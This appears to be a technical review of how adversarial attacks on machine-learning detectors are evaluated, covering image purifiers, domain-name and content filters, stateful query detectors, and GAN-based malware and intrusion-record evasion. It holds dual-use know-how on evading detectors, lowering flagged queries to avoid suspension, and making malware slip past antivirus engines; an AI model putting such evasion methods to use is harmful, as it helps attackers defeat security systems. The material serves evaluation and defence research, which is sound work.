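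As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry is an adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The iteratively trained Wide ResNet of Madry and colleagues has 44.04%, so it misclassifies 56% of images under AutoAttack, including the 13% it gets wrong without an attack. AdvGAN had a 20.8% success rate against a similar network when the attack was designed without knowledge of the defence. The networks differ, and AdvGAN's attacks may have counted as successes only if they produced a particular wrong answer, but the 20.8% figure clearly doesn't estimate what an attacker who knows the defence can do.

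The leaderboard also shows why fixed tests should be supplemented with adaptive attacks. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All originally reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and restarting its black-box component 30 times lowered it to 7.40%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defence reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network. The entry now in second place would rank first on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. None of the adaptive results on the CIFAR-10 list comes from a trained generator.

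RobustBench leaves out defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard test is reliable for them. That excludes Defense-GAN and diffusion purifiers, so each paper on purification has to supply its own adaptive attack.

A high success rate with AutoAttack can also mislead because the attack would mostly fail against a system with a detector. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255, and calls the benchmark unrealistic for that reason. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, so the result doesn't show how well an attack designed to fool both the model and the detector would do.

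### One diffusion purifier as a route to eight others

*Shared Vulnerabilities* (July 2026) tests whether adversarial images made against one purifier also work against others. Its attack, PGDTransfer, is iterative and uses no trained generator. It runs PGD through a light diffusion purifier and a ResNet-50 classifier for 40 steps per image, averaging the gradient over five random draws at each step. Wang and colleagues then tested the finished images on the same ResNet-50 with other purifiers in front of it.

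The table shows six of the nine victim models at a perturbation limit of 4/255. "Plain PGD" does not account for purification. In the last column, the attacker computes the attack using a mean filter, a simple blur, in place of the diffusion purifier.

| Purifier | Errors with no attack | Plain PGD | PGDTransfer through diffusion | PGDTransfer through mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 51.4% |
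| mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Against the diffusion purifiers, plain PGD does barely better than no attack. Excluding the ResNet-50 with no purifier, PGDTransfer averages 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for plain PGD. Including it raises PGDTransfer's average to 80.4%. None of the eight purifiers used a GAN.

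The 2018 gradient approximation of Athalye and colleagues, combined with averaging over random draws, reached 77.6% against the mean filter but only 15.8% against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues explain that a diffusion purifier noticeably alters even a clean image, so treating the purifier as if it did nothing gives a poor gradient. Someone who reused the 2018 attack unchanged would have concluded that DiffPure was fairly safe, which is the mistake Tramèr and colleagues describe.

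The main limit on the claim is the shared classifier. The surrogate and all nine victims use the same ResNet-50, so the attacker fully knows half of each defended system. Wang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the purifier. They argue that the shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, and the last column supports this, since images made through the mean filter rarely fool DiffPure. So sharing the classifier is not enough for transfer, though it may still be necessary. In the same study, plain PGD examples made on this ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended classifiers only 2.8% of the time.

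The experiment is evidence that keeping the choice of purifier secret gives a classifier little protection if attackers know the classifier. It didn't test a company's private classifier behind its own purifier, so it doesn't fully support the paper's broader warning that purifiers "may no longer provide reliable protection".

### What adapting means for a generator

To adapt a generator G to a defence, the attacker has to retrain it with the defence included. For a purifier g, the loss that rewards fooling the victim f would use f(g(x + G(x))) in place of f(x + G(x)). If g has no usable gradient, the attacker would approximate one, and if g is random, the attacker would average over several draws. The perturbation budget has to stay the same. The generator then learns changes that, on average, still fool the victim after purification.

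Training a generator through a diffusion purifier would be slow. PGDTransfer takes 40 steps and 2.3 minutes per image, or about 3.5 seconds per step. At that speed, one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take about seven weeks. PGDTransfer could alter about 30,000 images in that time, so the generator would save time only if the attacker meant to alter more than that. A smaller training set would lower that number but might produce a weaker generator.

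Some papers have adapted generators to adversarial training, but not consistently. Xiao and colleagues adapted theirs to the public network of the MNIST challenge, but not to the defended networks in the table above. The AT-GAN paper adapted its generator to adversarial training, but did not cap the size of the change. *Shared Vulnerabilities* gave FAP access to an adversarially trained network, but used only iterative attacks against purifiers. None of the three papers trained a generator through a purifier.

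If an adapted generator fails, the defence may be strong or the generator may have been poorly trained. An iterative attack with the same access helps to show which. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, FAP reached 30.0%, close to PGD's 32.2%. If PGD had reached 80%, FAP's 30% would have been little evidence of the network's robustness.

Xiao and colleagues propose that defenders use AdvGAN to generate examples quickly for adversarial training. But Tramèr and colleagues found that training on a weak attack can leave a network less robust than ordinary adversarial training does. A defender who trained on AdvGAN's output would need to test the network against other attacks, since resistance to AdvGAN alone might only mean that the network had learned the patterns in that generator's examples.

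### Where an unaware test is the right one

Some attackers don't know what defences they face. A company may add a purifier without announcing it, and an attacker who has already trained a generator may keep sending the same images. An unaware test, in which the attack isn't adapted to the defence, estimates how often that attacker would succeed. The company could reasonably use it to decide whether the purifier is worth installing now.

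A success rate measured with attacks that don't account for the defence holds only until attackers learn about it. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries to the system, though query limits and monitoring may slow that attacker down. One successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but no number of failed attacks proves that it can't, especially if they weren't designed to get around it.

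An attack that ignores the defence can also expose a faulty adaptive test. Thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the white-box attack in its original evaluation. Adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues built a better white-box attack that lowered accuracy to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

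## Does the attack survive thresholds, query limits and other security rules?

Attack papers usually measure only whether the model gives a wrong answer. When a company uses a model as a security filter, an adversarial example also has to get past the company's other rules. Software may check the file's format and size before the model scores it. An alarm threshold then turns the score into a decision to accept or block the input. The company may also limit how many inputs each account can submit, watch the sequence of submissions for signs of an attack, and send doubtful cases to a person.

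### The alarm threshold

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. A lower threshold raises both rates, so a true-positive rate means little without the threshold in use, called the operating point. Papers usually state the operating point as a false-positive rate.

Suppose harmless inputs have scores that follow a normal curve. Malicious inputs have the same spread but score d standard deviations higher on average, with d = 4 before an attack and d = 2 after it. If the threshold lies z standard deviations above the harmless average, then

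share of malicious inputs caught = Φ(d − z)

where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. A 5% false-positive rate puts z at 1.64, and a 0.1% rate puts it at 3.09.

| | 5% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without an attack | 99% | 82% |
| Caught after the attack | 64% | 14% |
| Evasion rate of the attack | 36% | 86% |

The attack is the same in both columns. At the stricter operating point, the detector would miss 18% of malicious inputs even without an attack, so an evasion rate needs a baseline, just as an attack success rate does.

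Detectors of machine-generated domain names provide a real example. Some malware generates large numbers of these web addresses every day and uses them to contact its operators. *DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016) trained a GAN to produce names that a detector would mistake for ordinary ones. *CharBot* (Peck, Nie and colleagues, 2019) later tested detectors on DeepDGA's names and on names from its own generator, a simple program with no neural network. The table shows the share of names caught by two detectors trained partly on DeepDGA names.

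| Names from | Random forest, 1% false positives | Random forest, 0.1% | Neural network, 1% | Neural network, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| known malware | 96.4% | 82.6% | 98.9% | 83.2% |
| DeepDGA | 98.8% | 33.1% | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| CharBot | 66.0% | 44.0% | 43.3% | 27.8% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the two detectors look equally good against DeepDGA. At 0.1%, the random forest misses two thirds of DeepDGA's domain names, while the neural network misses about one in 18. CharBot evades the random forest more often than DeepDGA does at 1%, but less often at 0.1%.

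Not every number in these results can be right. One of the neural networks reportedly catches 24.25% of the names from another generator, DeceptionDGA, at a 1% false positive rate and 37.74% at 0.1%, but a single trained model can't catch more names at a stricter threshold.

Peck and colleagues consider 1% the highest false-positive rate that could still be useful and say that real systems often use 0.1%. They concede that even 0.1% may be too high. Some of their harmless names came from a stream of at least 10 billion lookups a day, and wrongly flagging 0.1% of those would cause about 10 million false alarms a day.

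An evaluation that uses a fixed score threshold should also state the false-positive rate. The Tricker tests counted an image as detected if its score exceeded 0.5, but that threshold may produce very different false-positive rates on different detectors.

### What studies of domain names leave out

*A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense* (Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, March 2026) examined 32 studies from 2016 to 2025. The review counts a defence as practical only if it takes less than 100 milliseconds per lookup and keeps false positives below 0.1%. It concludes that most proposed defences ignore these limits. Only 13 of the 32 studies address or report any measure related to deployment, while 29 report an evasion rate. The review doesn't count how many studies tested at a 0.1% false-positive rate, so that number could be well below 13.

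Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez's summary of GAN designs lists best evasion rates from 50% for the earliest type to 95.35% for one of the newest, but it doesn't give the matching false-positive rates. Some of the apparent progress could therefore come from stricter thresholds, which make any attack look better, or from weaker detectors. They advise readers to treat such comparisons as rough trends.

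The 100-millisecond limit is generous for a large network. Ten billion lookups a day is about 116,000 a second, so a detector that took 100 milliseconds for each would have to process about 11,600 at once. One defence cited in the review takes 1.91 milliseconds, so it would have to process only about 220 at once.

Detectors can also use information beyond the domain name, such as how often computers look it up. In *Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information* (2020), a detector with this information caught 20% of CharBot's names, 12 points more than a neural network that used only the names. The review attributes the missed 80% to the 0.1% limit, but a result at one threshold can't show whether the threshold or the detector caused the misses. The test was also partly artificial because no malware was known to use CharBot, so its names had no real traffic to measure.

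### Querying the victim to train a generator

AdvGAN's two black-box versions show how much an attacker can gain from queries. Both attack a local copy of the victim, which the static version trains once and the dynamic version keeps updating with new queries. Xiao and colleagues report these success rates:

| Victim | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
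| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The extra queries add 63 points on model A but only 7 on model C. The local copy had model C's architecture, which probably explains why the static version already did well there. An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly may need far fewer queries.

The paper doesn't report how many queries either version took, or the number of images used for copying and the number of training rounds, which readers would need to work it out. If the attacker uses M images and alters each one afresh in each of R rounds, the static version needs M queries and the dynamic version needs M·(R + 1). With a hypothetical 10,000 images and 50 rounds, the static version would need 10,000 queries and the dynamic version 510,000. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the static attack would take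 ten days and the dynamic one almost a year and a half.

The method also appears to rely on the victim's full class probabilities, since it trains the copy to match the victim's outputs. A security filter may return only "accepted" or "blocked". The 78.5% figure therefore applies to an attacker with generous access to the model's outputs, but not to its parameters.

### What a query costs

A filter's owner is unlikely to mind a holiday photograph but may suspend an account that keeps submitting forbidden images. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count flagged queries, the ones that the model assigns to a class it is meant to block, separately from the total:

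cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, Q_flagged is the number flagged, c₀ is the cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. They ran several attacks that query a model repeatedly to alter a single image. To reach a typical change of 8/255 on ImageNet, HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged. RayS needed only 328, but 244 of them were flagged. About half or more of the queries were flagged for every attack they examined.

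They then designed variants that make fewer flagged queries but more harmless-looking ones. On a commercial detector of sexual images, the original RayS made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the new version made 311, of which 79 were flagged. By the formula, the new version is better once a flag is weighted about as heavily as one ordinary query. The trade-off is much worse for some other attacks. A variant of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by less than half but made hundreds of times as many queries in total.

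These figures are for a typical image, not every image. The new version had reached the target size of 32/255 on half of the 200 test images after 79 flagged queries, a success rate of about 50%. The detector's interface also imposed no penalty for flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues note that Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations of its rules, and 79 flags is more than eleven times that number.

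*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) supports this way of counting but argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects instead that these attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the unflagged ones also use resources. Debenedetti and colleagues already recommend reporting both counts, which lets readers decide how to weight each kind of query.

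Neither count is available for AdvGAN. A static attacker copying a content filter would still have to submit some images that the filter blocks, so that the copy could learn what gets blocked. A dynamic attacker would probably have many more images flagged, because early versions of the generator often fail.

Transfer attacks need no queries to the victim, so Debenedetti and colleagues describe them as perfectly stealthy. The attacker still has to submit the finished image, though, and each failed attempt raises a flag. If a filter blocked images at the rates in the AdvGAN experiment and suspended an account at its seventh flag, an attacker with 10.3% success would get an average of 0.8 images accepted before the suspension. With 78.5% success, the average would be about 26. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, and the second leaves out any flags raised during the dynamic attacker's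 training.

### Watching the sequence of queries

An attack that improves one image through repeated queries has to submit many near-copies of it. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for such copies. The detector reduces each submitted image to 50 short codes and flags it if too many match those of an earlier image, whichever account sent it. In tests with five attacks on four datasets, it detected every attack, usually within two to six queries. When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within the limit of 100,000 queries per image.

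Detecting an attack is easier than flagging all of its queries. On MNIST, Blacklight detected every run of the Boundary attack but flagged only 61.6% of the queries. The number of queries before the first flag matters most if the defender bans flagged accounts, but the share of queries rejected matters more if the attacker can continue from another account. An evaluation should report both, along with false positives on harmless traffic.

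Blacklight's designers tested it against attackers who knew how it worked, but Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that newer adaptive attacks evade it, as does their own slightly modified version of an older attack. Their detector adds a second check, which looks for a pattern over time in the model's outputs. An attack produces such a pattern because each query depends on the model's earlier answers. Successive frames from a security camera resemble each other, as attack queries do, but Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in the model's outputs for them.

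Their detector had a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of at most 6%. They report rates of 97% and 42%, respectively, for an existing detector. The 6% is 60 times the 0.1% limit for domain names, but it is a share of query sequences rather than single inputs. A company that checked 10,000 harmless sequences a day would get up to 600 false alarms. It could run a second check before acting on them. For example, if the first check wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1%.

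Neither detector's published tests include AdvGAN. Blacklight's designers excluded attacks that train a copy of the victim, partly because adversarial training already works against them. AdvGAN's results seem to support this. Its black-box attack succeeded 90.1% of the time on MNIST model B without a defence, and between 10.3% and 12.2% of the time on adversarially trained versions. But Xiao and colleagues assumed the attacker didn't know about these defences, whereas someone querying a real defended system would be copying the defended model.

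Similarity checks might also affect the two versions of AdvGAN differently. The static version can send unrelated photographs, which would look like normal traffic. The dynamic version sends near-copies, because it alters the same photographs again in every round. A useful experiment would be to train the dynamic version through Blacklight and measure how far its success rate against the ResNet falls from 78.5% towards the static version's 10.3%.

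### End-to-end success

Suppose an attack fools the model on 80% of inputs when nobody interferes, and has a 10% chance of finishing before the system blocks the attacker. If the two are independent, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Without that assumption, the calculation is

overall success = P(finishes) × P(fools the model, given that it finishes)

and the second factor need not be 80%. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 finish. These may be the easiest images, which need few queries and so give the system few chances to react. All 100 could then fool the model, for an overall rate of 10%. Or the attempts that finish may be the ones that made only small, cautious changes, and perhaps 30 of them succeed, for a rate of 3%. The original two numbers are compatible with anything from 0% to 10%.

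Blocking an attacker while the generator is being trained affects every image it later produces. An average success rate of 8% could therefore mean that one attacker in ten gets a generator that works on 80% of images while the other nine get nothing. A blocked attacker may also be able to use a weaker attack. If a tenth of attackers completed AdvGAN's dynamic training against the ResNet and the rest had to use the static version, the average success rate would be 0.1 × 78.5% + 0.9 × 10.3%, or about 17%.

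Human review raises the same problem. Shaar and colleagues' LTA attack fooled classifiers 89.9% of the time, but people judged only 19.0% of its images to be original. Multiplying the two rates also gives 17%, here as an estimate of how often the attack would succeed if a person inspected every image. The true rate would be lower if the images that fool a classifier most reliably are also the most visibly altered. It could also be higher, because the participants knew that some images were modified and a busy moderator may not be looking for that.

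Evaluators have to run the attack against the complete system, with its limits and penalties switched on, to measure the overall rate directly. An attempt should count as a success only if the final input passes every stage. Logging where each failed attempt stopped would show which rule blocked it. The same run should include harmless traffic, because a system that blocks all traffic would also stop every attack.

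## How are attacks on malware and intrusion detectors judged?

An altered program has to get past the detector, run, and still do what its author wanted. Similarly, altered network traffic has to evade detection, arrive, and still carry out the intrusion. Pixel budgets and image-quality scores can't show whether the altered program or traffic still works.

Changing a single byte can stop a program from starting, while adding a large block of unused data may not affect how it runs. The usual budgets also don't suit many malware detectors, because their features are yes-or-no entries, such as whether a program uses the system function that deletes files. Going from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, so an L∞ budget below 1 forbids every change and a budget of 1 allows them all. Evaluators can count the changed entries instead, but the count is a poor guide to damage, because removing one function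 that a program relies on may break it, while adding fifty that it never uses may have no effect.

### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally describes the gap between feature space and problem space. A feature extractor φ turns each program z in problem space into a list of numbers x = φ(z) in feature space. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the detector accept x + δ, but there may be no real program with those features. This difficulty hardly arises with photographs, because an attacker can set every pixel independently.

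Pierazzi and colleagues give four conditions that an attack on real objects has to meet:

- Available transformations: the evaluation states which changes the attacker can make to the program, for example additions but no removals.
- Preserved semantics: the altered program still behaves like the original. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so evaluators run the same tests on both and compare the results.
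- Plausibility: a person who inspects the program finds nothing suspicious.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the attack survives routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

An attack can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, one early attack on Android malware detectors only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions. This doesn't change the app's behaviour, but a defender could remove any permission the app never uses.

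Building the real program usually changes other features too. A new function may need supporting code, and that code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η, so the altered program z′ has

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature and raises an alarm when the total is above zero. A malicious program scores 1.0. A feature-space attack adds two features worth −0.8 each, which lowers the score to −0.6, and the attack counts as a success. If the code needed to support those features in a real program also adds a third feature worth +0.9, the program scores 0.3 and the detector catches it.

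They also prove that success in feature space is necessary but not sufficient for success with real programs. If no permitted change to the feature list fools the detector, no altered program will fool it either, but a change that does fool it may not match any program. A feature-space success rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the same changes could achieve with real files.

Attackers can sometimes come close to the limit. Pierazzi and colleagues used a collection of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 to build altered apps that evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it. Their attack did not use a GAN, and each app took minutes to make.

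### MalGAN

MalGAN, one of the earliest and most widely used GAN attacks on malware detectors, works entirely in feature space. For *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) collected 180,000 programs from a sharing website, about 30% of them malware, and described each program by 160 yes-or-no entries, one per system function.

The generator receives a malicious program's list m, along with ten random numbers, and outputs a list of additions o′. The altered list is

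m′ = m OR o′

which has a 1 wherever either list does. The attack never removes an entry, because removing a function could break the program.

MalGAN trains its generator against a local copy of the detector, called the substitute detector, and updates that copy in every round, as AdvGAN's dynamic black-box version does. The substitute is trained on the real detector's labels for altered lists and harmless programs. It replaces a GAN's discriminator, but it distinguishes malware from harmless programs rather than generated lists from real ones.

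Hu and Tan tested six detectors, which caught between 92% and 96% of the test malware before the attack. The table gives the share of altered test malware that five of them caught afterwards. The last column comes from *Mal-D2GAN*, in which Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) reran MalGAN on their own set of 20,000 programs.

| Detector | Hu and Tan, shared training data | Hu and Tan, separate training data | Rerun by Hoang and colleagues |
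|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.19% | 0.80% | 31.80% |
| Logistic regression | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.43% |
| Decision tree | 0.16% | 2.11% | 6.33% |
| Support vector machine | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.20% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% | 37.15% |

Hu and Tan don't report building or running a program from any altered list. Banning removals prevents one way of breaking a program, but it doesn't show that a working program with the new entries exists.

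The same gap affects training. In the experiment, the detector labelled lists, but a commercial product accepts files, so a real attacker would have to build a program for every altered list that the substitute needed labelled. The shared-data test had about 32,400 malicious programs for training after setting aside validation data, and training could run for 100 passes, so the attacker would have to build up to 3.2 million programs.

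Hu and Tan also put no limit on the number of additions, and they don't report how many the generator made. A good control would have been to add the same entries to every malicious program, or to switch on all 160. If that also fooled the detectors, MalGAN's near-perfect success would be weak evidence that its generator was effective. Another of their results suggests that the altered lists had a lot in common. After they retrained the random forest on altered lists, it caught 100% of them, including those in the test set. Retraining MalGAN against the new detector brought the detection rate back to zero, and ten rounds of this gave the same result each time.

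Later papers criticised how much the attacker and the detector share. Hu and Tan's separate-data test gives each side a different 40% of the programs, but all the programs come from the same website and both sides use the same 160 features. Kawai, Ota and Dong (2019) objected to this in their paper on an improved MalGAN. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), they drew up the attacker's and the detector's lists of functions from different data and trained the attack on a single malicious program. A 2019 conference poster on training GANs to generate adversarial malware also called it a strong assumption that an attacker can fully identify the features. It added that function lists alone are of limited use for getting past real malware classifiers. Hu and Tan had argued that an attacker could work out the type of feature by submitting test programs. This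 is plausible, but the attacker would still need to find out which 160 system functions the detector reads.

MalGAN's weaker results in the rerun may only mean that training stopped too early. In Hu and Tan's test, the detection rate took about 40 passes through the data to settle near zero, while Hoang and colleagues trained for 20 passes on a much smaller dataset. Their own attack, Mal-D2GAN, brought detection below 2.4% for every detector. Its lead over MalGAN is hard to interpret because the two attacks faced different detectors. The random forest caught 94.74% of unaltered test malware in the Mal-D2GAN test and 97.10% in the MalGAN test. Mal-D2GAN still uses 160 yes-or-no features, and Hoang and colleagues trained the attack and the detectors on the same data.

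### IDSGAN

A network intrusion detector reads a record of each connection, with features such as its duration and number of failed logins. In *IDSGAN* (2018), Lin, Shi and Xue used a GAN to alter such records from NSL-KDD, a public dataset with 41 features per connection. The features fall into four groups: basic facts about the connection, its content, the traffic of the past two seconds, and the past 100 connections. The last two groups count only earlier connections to the same machine or service.

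Lin and colleagues tried to keep each attack working by fixing the feature groups they considered essential to it. For denial of service, which floods a machine with traffic, they fixed the basic facts and the two-second traffic, and the generator could change the other 23 features. For two kinds of attack that gain unauthorised access, they fixed the basic facts and the content. The discriminator learned to copy the real detector's classifications, much as MalGAN's substitute does.

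The table shows the share of denial-of-service records that each detector caught. For the last column, the generator had to keep 12 more features unchanged, so it could change only 11.

| Detector | No attack | 23 features changeable | 11 features changeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.37% | 0.04% | 25.66% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.94% | 0.00% | 0.62% |
| Neural network | 82.70% | 1.56% | 48.44% |
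| Logistic regression | 79.85% | 1.23% | 34.00% |
| Decision tree | 75.13% | 0.38% | 10.49% |
| Random forest | 73.28% | 1.32% | 25.98% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.22% | 0.92% | 70.97% |

The result depends heavily on which features the generator may change. Depending on that choice, the nearest-neighbours detector catches anywhere from almost nothing to nearly as much as it did without an attack. Which column applies to a real attacker depends on the features that attacker could control, and the experiment can't show which those are. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not apply IDSGAN to raw traffic.

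Some of the permitted changes produce records of traffic that could not exist. Suppose a flood opens 200 connections to one machine within two seconds, with no other traffic on the network. The last 100 connections then all went to that machine. The generator has to keep the two-second count of 200, but in the 23-feature test it could change the record to show that only three of the last 100 connections went there. It could also add failed logins to a flood that never reaches a login screen. The method rounds yes-or-no features to 0 or 1 but does not round counts, so a record might contain 2.4 failed logins.

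The results for the unauthorised-access attacks need a different caution. Lin and colleagues use a measure called the evasion increase rate:

EIR = 1 − (detection rate after the attack / detection rate before it)

The EIR is only informative alongside the original detection rate. For logistic regression the EIR is 100%, but the detector caught only 0.64% of these records before the attack and none afterwards. None of the seven detectors caught more than 12.66% before the attack, mainly because the training data contained few examples.

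Newer work still uses the same basic design. The GAN in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) divides each record into changeable and fixed features, generates new values for the changeable ones, and rejoins the two parts. Without a further check, this procedure does not ensure that the new values agree with the fixed ones.

### Old traffic, wrong labels and shuffled dates

NSL-KDD was already old when IDSGAN used it. It is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 competition dataset, whose traffic came from a simulated network in 1998. *Review of Generative Models in Generating Synthetic Attack Data for Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that most security datasets still come from simulated attacks, because organisations can't share their own data, and that the scenarios are often narrow. The review's own experiment also uses NSL-KDD. An attack's success on this dataset is weak evidence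 that it would work against a detector trained on a modern company's traffic.

A newer dataset is not necessarily better. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) found mistakes in how the popular CICIDS2017 dataset groups packets into connections and labels them. Correcting these mistakes affected more than a fifth of the traffic records. Wrong labels distort evasion rates. If 100 of 1,000 "attack" records are really harmless, a perfect detector lets those 100 through and appears to miss 10% of attacks.

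For malware, the order of the data also matters. Many studies, including Hu and Tan's, split their programs at random into training and test sets. A detector can then be trained on malware from 2024 and tested on malware from 2022, although no real detector can learn from programs that don't exist yet. A random split also tends to put close relatives of the same malicious program in both sets. A time-ordered split uses programs from before a certain date for training and later ones for testing. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) applied this rule to 129,000 Android apps and found that the usual practice had inflated published detection results.

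The effect of a time-ordered split on an attack's success rate is harder to predict. The detector would probably miss more new malware even without an attack, which would raise the raw evasion rate. But the generator would also have to work on malware unlike any in its training data, which could lower the rate. Evaluators would need to order both training sets by date and report the detector's results on unaltered new malware alongside the attack's results. Neither MalGAN nor IDSGAN was tested this way.

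These are examples of a wider problem. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults and found at least three in each. The faults include unrepresentative samples, wrong labels, test information leaking into training, unrealistic threat models and evaluation only in the laboratory.

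More recent figures come from *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review whose current version covers 289 publications from January 2021 to June 2026. It classifies 45.3% as offline proofs of concept and none as validated in sustained real use. Among the 231 publications with original experiments, only 6.9% report repeated runs. The review also checked 150 pairs of results to see whether they could be compared fairly, and none used equivalent data splits and preprocessing. Its percentages don't apply directly to attack papers, because it covers GANs as a defence and includes attack-generation papers only if they also test a defence, but the two kinds of research share many datasets and research practices. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues argue that a random split can't support claims about new threats or changing data, which need a split by time,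 malware family, device or network.

### Tests on working programs

A few recent studies go beyond lists of features. In *When GANs meet LLMs*, Dondapati, Gurram and Botacin (2026) tested MalGAN and two of its successors on lists of 1,500 functions, ten times as many as in earlier work. Up to 99% of the altered lists evaded detection. However, the GANs could remove functions and usually did, which would have broken the program.

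They then used a language model to write working programs that matched the GANs' feature lists, and these programs evaded up to 20 commercial antivirus engines. This result can't be compared with the 99%, because it counts engines and the 99% is a share of feature lists. It is also the best result among thousands of variants, whose detection rates ranged from low to high. Because the language model wrote new programs rather than altering existing ones, an evaluator can't check whether they preserve an original's behaviour and would instead have to test whether they meet their specifications.

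Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison between the two spaces in *Learning to Look Benign*. Their attack uses a generator but no discriminator. It adds a set number of functions to a malicious program's list and removes none. The table shows how much malware their detector still caught, averaged over 20 training runs. Without an attack, the detector caught 87.5%.

| Functions added | Chosen by the generator | Most common in harmless software | Chosen at random |
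|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

This design is much more informative than MalGAN's. It states the number of additions explicitly, and comparison with the two simpler methods shows how much the generator contributes. Random additions have almost no effect, so longer lists alone don't explain the evasion. Adding the 50 most common functions lets about half of the malware evade the detector without training a generator.

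The attack was also unstable. With 20 additions, the standard deviation across the 20 runs was 18 percentage points, so a single run could easily have left detection at 15% or at 45%. The random split may also have helped, because Dautartas and colleagues took harmless files directly from installed applications, and files from one application could have ended up in both the training and the test data.

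For the real-file test, they added 50 functions to each of ten malicious programs and submitted both versions to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. On average, 48.7 of about 71 engines flagged the originals and 22.3 flagged the altered versions. The attack's success rate depends on how evasion is defined. An organisation that blocked any file flagged by even one engine would have stopped all ten altered files, since at least 12 engines flagged each of them. An attacker who had to get past only one engine that flagged the original would succeed about 54% of the time on average, assuming that no engine flagged only the altered version. Both success rates, zero and 54%, are well below the 94.6% of test malware that evaded the laboratory detector with the same number of additions.

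The drop from 48.7 engines to 22.3 may also have little to do with the generator, because antivirus engines often recognise known files by exact patterns that almost any alteration can disturb. Random additions would help test this, but Dautartas and colleagues tried them only on their own detector, not on the ten real files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes an older experiment in which random modifications did nearly as well as Gym-malware, an early attack that learned by trial and error to modify real files. Gym-malware evaded its target between 10% and 24% of the time on 200 test programs, only about two percentage points more often than the random modifications did.

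### Checking that the attack still works

Dautartas and colleagues distinguish three levels of preserved function. An altered file may have a valid format but fail to start, start but no longer do harm, or do everything the original did. They designed their modification to reach the third level, but for the ten real files they report only the number of engines that raised an alarm.

*Tarallo* (2025) tests an attack that doesn't use a GAN. It checks directly whether altered programs behave like the originals by running each version five times in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. The behaviour matched in 89% of cases. Repeated runs help because a program may behave differently from one run to the next. A sandbox can still miss differences, since some programs show only part of their behaviour there.

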